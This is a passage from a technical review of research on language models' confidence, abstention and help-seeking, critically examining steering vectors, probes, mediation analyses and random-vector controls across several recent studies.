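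Two of the measures compared with confidence were weak. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of questions, which were then scored as zero, and the ten numbers used to summarise the embeddings captured only 23% of their variation. Nothing directly measured how familiar the subject was to the model. Confidence alone also left much of the behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is perfect prediction. The 77% threshold is uncertain too, because it comes from a regression that includes difficulty, while the published coefficients for confidence alone imply a threshold of 56%.

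Competition between the choices could produce the same correlation. Suppose the logit of choice 5, the option to abstain, is always 2, and the model picks whichever choice has the highest logit. If the other four choices have logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the model answers. If they have logits of 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 1, it abstains. Its first-phase confidence would be 92% on the first question and 31% on the second, so abstention would track confidence even though the model never separately estimated its chance of being right.

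Kumaran and colleagues accept that an account of this kind fits their results for log-probability confidence. Their evidence that more is involved comes from verbal confidence, which they collected in a separate run by showing each model its own first-phase answer. In all four models, adding verbal confidence to a regression that already included log-probability confidence improved the prediction of abstention. In GPT-4o, for example, it raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. Yet verbal confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. (The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's log-probability confidence, apparently from the questions used for temperature scaling.) The improvement in predicting abstention therefore probably doesn't come from better information about which answers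 are right.

### Steering the decision

To build a steering vector, the researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with choice 5 available, and computed a margin for each:

m = (highest probability among the four options) − (probability of abstaining)

The researchers selected 25 of the 75 questions with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, choosing them so that no digit from 1 to 4 was much more common in one group than in the other. In the high group, Gemma gave its answer an average probability of 64% and abstention 12%. In the low group, the averages were 29% and 27%. The researchers computed and scaled the vector as in the study of verbal confidence, but used activations at the last token of the prompt. They then added or subtracted it at various strengths, one layer at a time, on new questions.

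Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

As a rough estimate, the questions Gemma declined when steered towards low confidence were only somewhat harder than those it still answered. Out of every 100 questions, it got 33.5 × 0.592 = 19.8 right when steered towards low confidence and 93 × 0.537 = 49.9 right when steered towards high confidence. If the answers it gave under low-confidence steering stayed the same under high-confidence steering, then 30.1 of the 59.5 added answers were correct, or about 51%, compared with 59.2% of the original answers.

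Gemma's log-probability confidence would have sorted the questions better. If Gemma had answered only the third of the questions on which its first-phase confidence was highest, about 67% of those answers would have been right, assuming normally distributed confidence and, as in the full set of questions, an overall accuracy of 55% and an AUROC of 0.63. The small drop in accuracy is still compatible with steering that acts on confidence, because raising every confidence estimate by the same amount would gradually bring in answers that are less likely to be right. But a general push towards answering would produce much the same pattern.

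Text alone can produce a similar pattern. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted one sentence expressing confidence or doubt and recorded whether models then answered the problem or delegated it. The rate of delegation changed by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases, but whether a model switched its decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem unaided. Manipulating apparent confidence can therefore have a large effect on behaviour without making use of the model's knowledge.

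### Is the steering result circular?

The vector comes from the token at which Gemma chooses a digit, and it contrasts cases where the model strongly preferred answering with cases where answering and abstaining were almost tied. It may therefore encode the choice itself, a preference for digits 1 to 4 over digit 5. Adding such a vector would reduce abstention even if the model had no representation of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose this prompt deliberately so that steering would act on the signals that guide the decision, but those signals are hard to separate from the decision itself.

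They tried to find out how steering worked with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. It multiplies the effect of steering on the mediator by the effect of the mediator on abstention, then divides by the total effect. They used two mediators:

- The confidence shift is the change in the highest probability among the four options minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Its contribution to the log odds was −0.55 out of a total of −0.82, or 67.1%.
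- The policy shift is the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. It contributed 26.2%.

They conclude that steering mainly changed confidence and left the threshold largely alone.

However, the confidence shift is the change in m. Gemma picks the most probable digit, so it abstains when m is negative and answers when m is positive. Any intervention that changes its choices must therefore change m.

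Suppose Gemma gives its best option 37% and abstention 25%, the averages without steering. A vector then lowers only the logit of digit 5, the abstention option, until the probability of abstaining falls to 12%. The probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the best option rises to 0.37 × 0.88/0.75, or about 43%. The mediator therefore shifts 19 percentage points towards answering. The analysis would attribute this shift to confidence, even though the best option's probability relative to the other three has not changed.

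The percentages are also only a rough guide. A further effect of −0.32, or 39% of the total, passed through neither mediator, so the three shares add up to more than 130%. The researchers attribute this to the non-linear relationship between log odds and probability.

Their controls rule out some other explanations, but not a preference for answering over abstaining. They used only correct answers, balanced the digits from 1 to 4, and tested the vector on questions they had not used to build it. When they controlled for difficulty, the share of the confidence shift was 71.0%. The supplement reports no test with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect any vector of that length would have had. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, but a preference for answering would also produce opposite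 effects.

The first phase provides the best evidence against circularity because it did not include choice 5. Confidence in that phase predicts later abstention, so at least the correlation is not circular. The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. The probes explained 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. The activations also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both confidence measures. Gemma therefore has information relevant to abstaining before it has the option to abstain.

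This result comes from decoding, though, and the steering used a different vector. The researchers also don't know what the additional information is. It does not seem to be knowledge of whether the answer is right, because adding a correctness probe to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

Building the vector from first-phase activations would be a better test, since that vector would be very unlikely to encode a preference for choice 5. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* ran a similar test in Gemma 4. It took a direction for verbal confidence from a phase without abstention, and this direction shifted the model's later decisions about whether to abstain. Without running a new experiment, the researchers could also rescale the steered probabilities so that the four real options add up to 100%, then check whether steering makes the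 leading option stand out more. In the example above, the leading option would have 49% both before and after steering.

### Telling the model where to set the threshold

The fourth phase varied the threshold instead of the confidence. The prompt told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if the estimate was above T%. All four models abstained more often as T rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted whether they abstained. In GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24, and confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects.

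A model that simply became more reluctant as the number in the prompt rose would also abstain more. How a model trades its confidence off against the threshold is more informative. A model that followed the instruction exactly and had 80% confidence would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%, and each extra point of confidence would raise the switching point by one. The fitted values were:

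| Model | Threshold at which the model abstains half the time, given 80% confidence | Rise in that threshold per extra point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 |

DeepSeek came close to the ideal on both measures, but its decisions were the least sharp. At 80% confidence, all four models abstained more readily than the instruction required.

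With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analyses because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore show how models abstain when a prompt succeeds in making them do so, but don't establish that models generally act on their confidence.

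### Games that reward self-knowledge

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their confidence without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model is given a teammate's results on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible. A model that can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

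Many models used their confidence to some extent when deciding whether to answer. Ackerman controlled for surface features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty, then correlated the decision to answer with whether the model had answered correctly in an earlier test. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Replacing correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities gave correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Models therefore acted on their uncertainty more than the correlations with correctness suggest, but their uncertainty predicted their errors imperfectly.

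Surface features often had as much influence, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

In this game, the token for delegating may be the most likely one whenever no single answer token has a high probability. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model only wrote whether it would answer or delegate. Models could still succeed, so competition between the delegating token and the answer tokens cannot explain all of the results.

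A second game tested whether models can predict their own answers. The model was told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was, and had to give a different one. In a comparison condition, it was told only that its earlier answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as much as perfect self-prediction would require. They also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at first, so some of the changes may have come from unstable answers rather than self-prediction.

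Models could also act on low confidence by thinking for longer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that models are generally more accurate when they report higher confidence, but they don't consistently reason for longer when they report low confidence. Anthropic's models often reasoned more briefly when they were confident, while several open-weight models reasoned for longer.

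### Do decisions change with the stakes?

An instructed threshold tells a model when to abstain. In ordinary use, a model has to work this out from the cost of an error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering pays on average if

C ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

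If the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1, the model should answer whenever its confidence is at least 9%, but if the penalty is 100, it should require 99%. Yet the models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, rarely abstained, and did so at about the same rate across this range. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

This is close to the test of probabilistic transfer that Lippl and colleagues propose, and the models failed it. Wang and colleagues also show that applying the formula to the models' own stated confidence would have greatly reduced their losses. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, divided by the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.537 to −0.087. But always abstaining would have scored zero, so the gain shows that the model ignored the penalty and is little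 evidence that its confidence would have been useful. The formula also relies on stated confidence, which may differ from the confidence that guides the decision.

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, built on the abstention study by letting models consult an expert for a price. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy a, a fixed fee c and a further cost w for waiting. A right answer earned one point whoever gave it, so a model should ask for help only if

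C < a − c − w.

If the expert is right 80% of the time and the total penalty for asking is 0.1, a model should ask when its confidence is below 70%. The researchers measured confidence much as Kumaran and colleagues had, in a separate prompt with no option to ask for help. All seven models in their main experiment, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, asked for help more often when their confidence was lower.

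The models responded far less to the value of the help. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no penalties, should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. When waiting carried a penalty of 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert scored worse than a wrong answer from the model, so asking was a mistake at any level of confidence. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

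Difficulty with arithmetic probably explains part of the failure. The models had to choose in a single token, with reasoning switched off. On purely numerical problems, they picked the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when given the accuracies and the cost, and 83.4% to 99.7% when given both expected scores. A model may therefore have a usable confidence signal but be unable to combine it with the cost in one step.

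You et al. also patched activations between runs on the same question with different costs or wording, and compared the results with random changes of equal size. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patching in both directions moved the decision as they had predicted. The steering experiment on Gemma lacked this kind of random control, but these patches transferred information about costs and wording, not confidence.

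Fine-tuning reduced the points models lost through poor choices by 59% to 87% on new questions with similar scoring. But it made their choices less consistent between conditions where asking for help had the same expected score, which suggests they had not learned a general way to compare the expected scores of answering and asking for help.

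## Does the signal track being right, or readiness to commit?

In the four-phase abstention study, verbal confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline but was a poor guide to which answers were right. This suggests that verbal confidence isn't mainly an estimate of correctness. A doctor who says "I'm sure it's measles" may think the diagnosis is very likely right, may have decided to stand by it whatever the odds, or may talk that way about everything. Similarly, a direction that changes a model's stated confidence or its rate of abstention could represent an estimate of correctness, readiness to commit to the answer, or a style of speaking.

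### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to separate the first two. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate run that did not mention abstaining. In a third run, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. The decision–truth gap compares how well a confidence measure predicts that choice with how well it predicts whether the answer is right:

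gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

Here the AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model keeps has higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withholds. When Gemma 4 31B answered hard multiple-choice trivia and rated its confidence on a ten-label scale, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention but only 0.53 for correctness. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness.

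Four models each answered two sets of questions without written reasoning. The gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for the ten-label ratings, from −0.05 to +0.25 for ratings from 0 to 100, and from −0.06 to +0.14 for log-probability confidence. In four reasoning models, the gap for the ten-label ratings was positive in 15 of 16 comparisons, with a median of +0.16.

Gemma 4's decisions to abstain were nearly unrelated to correctness. It withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. A measure that predicted these decisions perfectly, and contained no other information, would have an AUROC for correctness of only 0.51. Part of the gap therefore reflects how poorly the model's abstentions matched its errors.

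### The thresholding objection

A gap can also arise when confidence is a good estimate of correctness. The well-calibrated model in the earlier example had 60% confidence in 50 answers and 90% confidence in another 50, and its AUROC for correctness was 0.70. If that model abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The gap is then +0.30, larger than any that Kumaran found with the main abstention prompt.

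Kumaran raises this objection and tries to answer it by removing from verbal confidence whatever it shares with log-probability confidence. A straight-line fit predicts one from the other, and the analysis uses what is left over:

residual = verbal confidence − (a + b × log-probability confidence)

Kumaran uses log-probability confidence as a proxy for the evidence that an answer is right, because it was the best predictor of correctness in these four models. He then removes it from verbal confidence and tests what the residual predicts. Kumaran reasons that if verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If verbal confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. The results matched the second prediction. For the ten-label ratings, the residual's median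 AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran instead removed verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, the residual still predicted both, with median AUROCs of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

However, the residual of a noisy estimate would predict nothing only if the noise affected the rating but not the decision to abstain. In Kumaran's own version of that account, the model abstains when its verbal confidence falls below a threshold, so the noise affects both. Suppose the rating is the sum of evidence and noise, independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the model abstains on the half of the questions with the lowest ratings. Subtracting the evidence leaves pure noise, which predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 but correctness only at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.5.

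This noise could be systematic. A model might consistently overrate answers that contain a famous name, and the same mistake would make it keep those answers. The residual analysis cannot distinguish such a mistaken estimate from a readiness to commit.

Kumaran also points out that the residual's AUROC for correctness was sometimes well below 0.5, meaning that lower residuals went with more right answers, which extra evidence of correctness could not explain. But ties in the ratings can produce this reversal, because the residual ranks answers with the same rating in the reverse order of their log-probability confidence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 rated nearly every answer 100. Log-probability confidence then had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness, and the residual had 0.215, close to the 0.20 that reversing the log-probability ranking would give.

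A regression that includes all the measures avoids the problem with ties. Typically, each verbal measure by itself accounted for only about 2% of what the regression could explain about correctness, while the stronger of the two accounted for 34% of what it could explain about abstention. Verbal confidence therefore contains something that is associated with commitment but has little to do with being right. This may be a disposition or a set of mistaken beliefs about which answers are right.

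### A decision before the request

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The cosine similarity between their weights was −0.01, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. Along the decision direction, the answers fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the share the model later withheld (15.3%). Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.64.

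The clusters suggest that whether the model would stand by an answer is largely determined before the model is asked. The difference between the two AUROCs is less informative, because the model computes its own decision, while correctness also depends on facts the model may have wrong.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran made one steering vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low log-probability confidence. The vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers of interest, so Kumaran removed from each its component along the other. Adding the resulting verbal vector at the token where Gemma 4 decides whether to abstain changed how often it did so. The effect was clear when steering towards low confidence and smaller when steering towards high confidence, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained even without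 steering.

The remainder of the log-probability vector also shifted abstention. The decision therefore seems to be sensitive to both directions, and the experiment gives no reason to call only the verbal one a commitment signal. The paper describes no comparison with random vectors and no attempt at the same separation in Gemma 3, where the two original vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80.

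### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar separation in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They worked mostly with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, they asked the model only to solve a problem, and they measured its accuracy over 50 attempts. In another, they asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem.

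In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar then computed the directions differently, by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and doing the same for accuracy. The two directions were weakly aligned when the model only rated itself (cosine similarity up to +0.26), but opposed when a single prompt asked it both to rate itself and to solve the problem (as low as −0.63). They call this reasoning contamination.

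The name overstates the experiment's result. The combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written a rating or a solution. The reversal therefore can't come from reasoning the model had already written. It may come from preparing to do both tasks, or from the different endings of the two prompts, since one ends with the word "Confidence" and a colon and the other ends with instructions for formatting the answer.

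Steering stated confidence during the combined task also made the model less accurate, and stronger steering did more damage. Miao and Ungar give no figures for the loss, but it led them to correct the ratings in a separate run:

1. A probe reads the model's activations at the end of the problem and predicts how often the model will solve it.
2. On a separate set of questions, the researchers measure the average confidence the model states at each steering strength.
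3. For each new problem, they choose the strength that should produce the probe's prediction, and apply it only while the model rates itself.

On competition mathematics, the correction greatly reduced the calibration error, here in percentage points:

| Model | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
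| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, and conclude that the models have the knowledge they need but fail to report it. The correction is good evidence that the probe works and that steering can control the stated number. But the experimenter supplies the link between the probe's prediction and that number, so the correction is weak evidence about what the models can do with their own information. Printing the probe's prediction would have given about the same calibration without steering.

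The steering vector may also carry something other than confidence. The researchers made it by giving the model each problem with 11 different framings, including one that told it to assume it was probably wrong. They then compared high and low ratings of the same problem. This removes differences in difficulty, as they intended, but it also removes whatever distinguishes problems the model can solve from those it can't. The remaining difference could be the tone that the framing asked for.

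### What a low cosine similarity proves

Perpendicular directions can carry correlated signals because the readings of two probes also depend on how the activations vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations h, the readings of two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ have covariance

Cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂,

which can be large even when w₁·w₂ is zero. Suppose a model writes the same number into two coordinates of its residual stream, and one probe reads the first coordinate while the other reads the second. The weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0, yet the two probes always give the same reading.

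Low cosine similarities are also expected by default. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, and errors in estimating two directions usually make them less similar. The value also depends on the method. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe weights gave less than 0.04, while the differences between averages gave up to +0.26. A difference between averages includes every coordinate that varies with the property, whereas a regression can ignore coordinates that add no new information.

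Miao and Ungar tested whether the model represents stated confidence separately from accuracy. For each property, they found ten directions in the activations that predicted it, then removed all ten. A probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96% without the confidence directions. When they removed a property's own directions, a probe could no longer predict it. If both probes had relied on the same quantity, removing either set of directions would have disabled both, so stated confidence and accuracy are largely different quantities in this model.

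But that may only restate the miscalibration in terms of activations. If a model's confidence rating is weakly correlated with its accuracy, no direction can predict both well. To explain the miscalibration, researchers would have to show that a signal of accuracy is available where the model forms its rating and that the rating doesn't depend on it. They could strengthen the accuracy direction and check whether the rating changes.

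*The Confidence Manifold* comes closest to testing this. On questions that invite misconceptions, steering along a learned correctness direction changed the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points between the two steering extremes. Steering along a random or a perpendicular direction changed it by less than one point. So a direction that predicts correctness can affect which answer a model gives. The experiment did not measure whether steering also affects how confident the model claims to be.

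### Hedging as a direction

Models also express doubt without being asked for a rating. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define an answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability that a listener who heard the answer would give to its claim, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". They had a larger model score the answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then subtracted the average activations for questions answered assertively from the average for questions answered with hedging.

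Adding the resulting vector made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. Vectors from different question sets pointed in similar directions, and a vector made from one set also changed hedging on the others. This is good evidence that a single direction can control hedging across short factual questions.

Hedging was more weakly correlated with semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on a second question set and 0.05 on a third. The 0.05 is misleading because Llama refused 43% of the questions in that set, and a model that always replies "I don't know" hedges as much as possible but has almost no semantic entropy. Refusals also count as high verbal uncertainty, so the vector may combine a cautious style with a readiness to decline.

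Ji and colleagues used the vector to make a model hedge more when its semantic entropy was high and its wording was assertive. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and its right answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%. But random vectors of the same strength also reduced confident wrong answers. On TriviaQA, these fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the hedging vector and to 20.1% with random vectors, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on the direction. On the second set, they fell from 40.2% to 26.2% with the hedging vector and to 35.2% with random vectors, so random vectors produced only about a third of the improvement. The steering experiment on Gemma 4 needs the same comparison with random vectors.

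### Answerability and abstention

A model may also abstain because a question has no right answer, for instance because it rests on a false premise. This is different from having low confidence in an answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared the two in five models by sorting questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that nobody could answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs were:

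| Predictor | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The answerability direction placed questions the model got wrong close to those it got right and far from unanswerable ones. This held when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the direction's training data, so the grouping did not come from the labels. The model's activations therefore seem to distinguish whether a question has an answer from whether the model has the right one.

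The 0.99 overstates how much the model knows, because a simple classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used real questions from an online forum. About a quarter of these rest on a false premise, but the test used equal numbers of sound and unsound questions. Predictions from Llama's activations scored 0.73, compared with 0.59 from the words alone and 0.53 from the token probabilities. Asking the model directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.65. Llama has a moderate internal signal of false premises, but its ordinary answers barely reflect it.

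The signal also affects behaviour less than it could. When Wagner told a model to check premises before answering, the model challenged sound and false premises alike. When Wagner gave that instruction only if a probe detected a problem, the share of justified challenges tripled.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar shortfall in the circuit they located in ten models, again including Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a small classifier on the activations of the circuit's components, and its decisions about when to abstain were on average 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the models' own preference for answering or abstaining. The models evidently lose some information about answerability when they combine these components into a decision. Neither study measured the angle between a direction for answerability and one for abstention in Llama, so the evidence that the model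 encodes them separately is indirect.

The two are related, however. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that steering along a direction for unanswerable questions makes models abstain. The method used steering to select that direction from several candidates, so some effect on abstention was to be expected. The stronger evidence is that the same direction also detected unanswerable questions in new datasets. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and safety refusals. If models do treat these cases differently, an experimenter who mixes them will find a direction that doesn't specifically represent any of them.

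### One confidence signal or several?

The steering results on Gemma 3 27B could come from a single signal that the model reads at different positions, rather than from separate signals. In the abstention study, steering just before the model answered or abstained had a large effect on abstention. In the rating study, steering just before the answer had no effect on the confidence the model later stated. These positions match in the text, but the model makes its decision at that token only in the abstention study. In the rating study, the answer was already fixed in the prompt, so steering could not change it, and any effect on the rating had to pass through later tokens. The counterpart to the abstention decision is the final colon in the rating study, where steering did affect the rating.

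The activations provide better evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations just before it chose an option explained a further 27% of the variance in its verbal confidence after accounting for log-probability confidence, and a further 45% of the variance in log-probability confidence after accounting for verbal confidence. The two measures may come from two signals, but a single estimate would give a similar result if each measure systematically distorted it in a different way.

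How closely verbal confidence follows correctness also depends on the task. In Gemma 3, verbal confidence was nearly as good a guide as log-probability confidence on open-ended trivia, but its AUROC was only 0.56 on the multiple-choice version of the harder trivia. Many of the wrong options there closely resembled the right one, and Gemma chose such an option in 76% of its mistakes. Among the reasoning models, verbal confidence reached an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-oss-120B on one set of questions, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than log-probability confidence in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. So verbal confidence does track correctness on some tasks, and log-probability confidence is not always the better proxy for evidence.

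Kumaran suggests that log-probability confidence resembles what neuroscience calls first-order confidence, and that verbal confidence resembles second-order confidence. If verbal confidence is second-order, it comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which should help a model catch its mistakes, as it seemed to do in the error-detection study. In the abstention experiments, however, the part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities do not explain hardly helped to identify mistakes. The two studies used different questions and decisions, so it is unclear whether they measured the same thing.

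Changing the stakes could separate an estimate of correctness from a readiness to commit. Researchers could tell a model that a wrong answer would have serious consequences, then ask how likely its existing answer is to be right. The consequences don't affect that probability, so an estimate of correctness should stay the same, while a readiness to commit should fall. The wording would first have to make the model abstain more often, which penalties in points have mostly failed to do. Kumaran's cautious prompt did increase abstention, with GPT-4o withholding 72% of its answers to the harder trivia, compared with 35% under a neutral prompt. But the prompt also included a warning that some questions had no correct option, which is a good reason to lower an estimate of correctness too.

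## What else does an intervention change?

If steering a model towards confidence makes it abstain less, its confidence seems to affect whether it answers. But the steering vector may also have made the model terser, more assertive, less cautious or worse at the task, and any of these changes could have affected abstention.

Off-target effects, meaning changes other than the intended one, are a nuisance for people who use steering to control a model and a bigger problem for people who use it to find out how the model works, because any of them could explain the result instead. Animal experiments have the same weakness, since silencing one brain area can disrupt others that depend on it.

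### How common are side effects?

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering one behaviour changes others. For each of 67 behaviours, such as initiative, empathy and disclosing uncertainty, they made a steering vector by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at five strengths on 96 prompts, using only vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Another language model scored every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

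Between 33 and 50% of the behaviour pairs tested showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this check was small and used a single random seed. The scores also depend on the judge. A second model agreed closely with the judge, but a human rater reached the preset level of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

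Steering mostly made responses either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation. This single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. It is a plausible confound for verbal confidence, because an elaborate answer has more room for doubts and qualifications. Correcting for length would not remove the confound, since length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

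In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The judge scored how explicitly a response expressed doubt, not the model's internal confidence. A thorough answer may mention more doubts even if the model's estimate of being right hasn't changed.

The cosine similarity of two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, though researchers often use it to judge whether using one vector will affect the other's behaviour. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects when they have opposite signs. This is the case for thoroughness and disclosure, where the thoroughness vector's effect on disclosure has the opposite sign to the disclosure vector's effect on thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions,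 18 to 26% had opposite signs. A confidence vector perpendicular to a caution vector may therefore still change how cautious the model is.

Ong and colleagues also built a forecasting method, which estimates how a vector will change activations a few layers later and then applies a probe for each behaviour. It correctly predicted the direction of change for 68 to 78% of the effects it ranked as largest. This could help researchers decide which side effects to measure first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the measurements. Side effects also matter in practice, since several studies have found that steering for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

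### What control vectors rule out

The most common control is a random vector of the same length (norm), which shows how much of an effect comes merely from disturbing the model. In one of Ji and colleagues' hedging experiments, a random vector produced most of the improvement.

Equal length is not always a fair match, however, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A random vector may have little effect simply because it lies mostly in directions that the model ignores. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

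KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of next token x without and with steering. If steering changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until its average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. If a vector still changes the target behaviour more than its matched controls do, general disruption is not the explanation.

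One test compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 320 matched random vectors. The anti-sycophancy vector shifted the difference between the logits of two possible answers by 4.23 on average. The random vectors shifted it by 1.12 on average, and none reached 4.23. The direction clearly mattered, although a typical random vector produced about a quarter of the effect.

Shuffling the labels tests whether any vector built from the same examples would work. The researchers keep every pair of contrasting examples but decide at random which member of each pair counts as positive. This preserves any quirks of the prompts and the calculation but is meant to break the vector's link with the concept.

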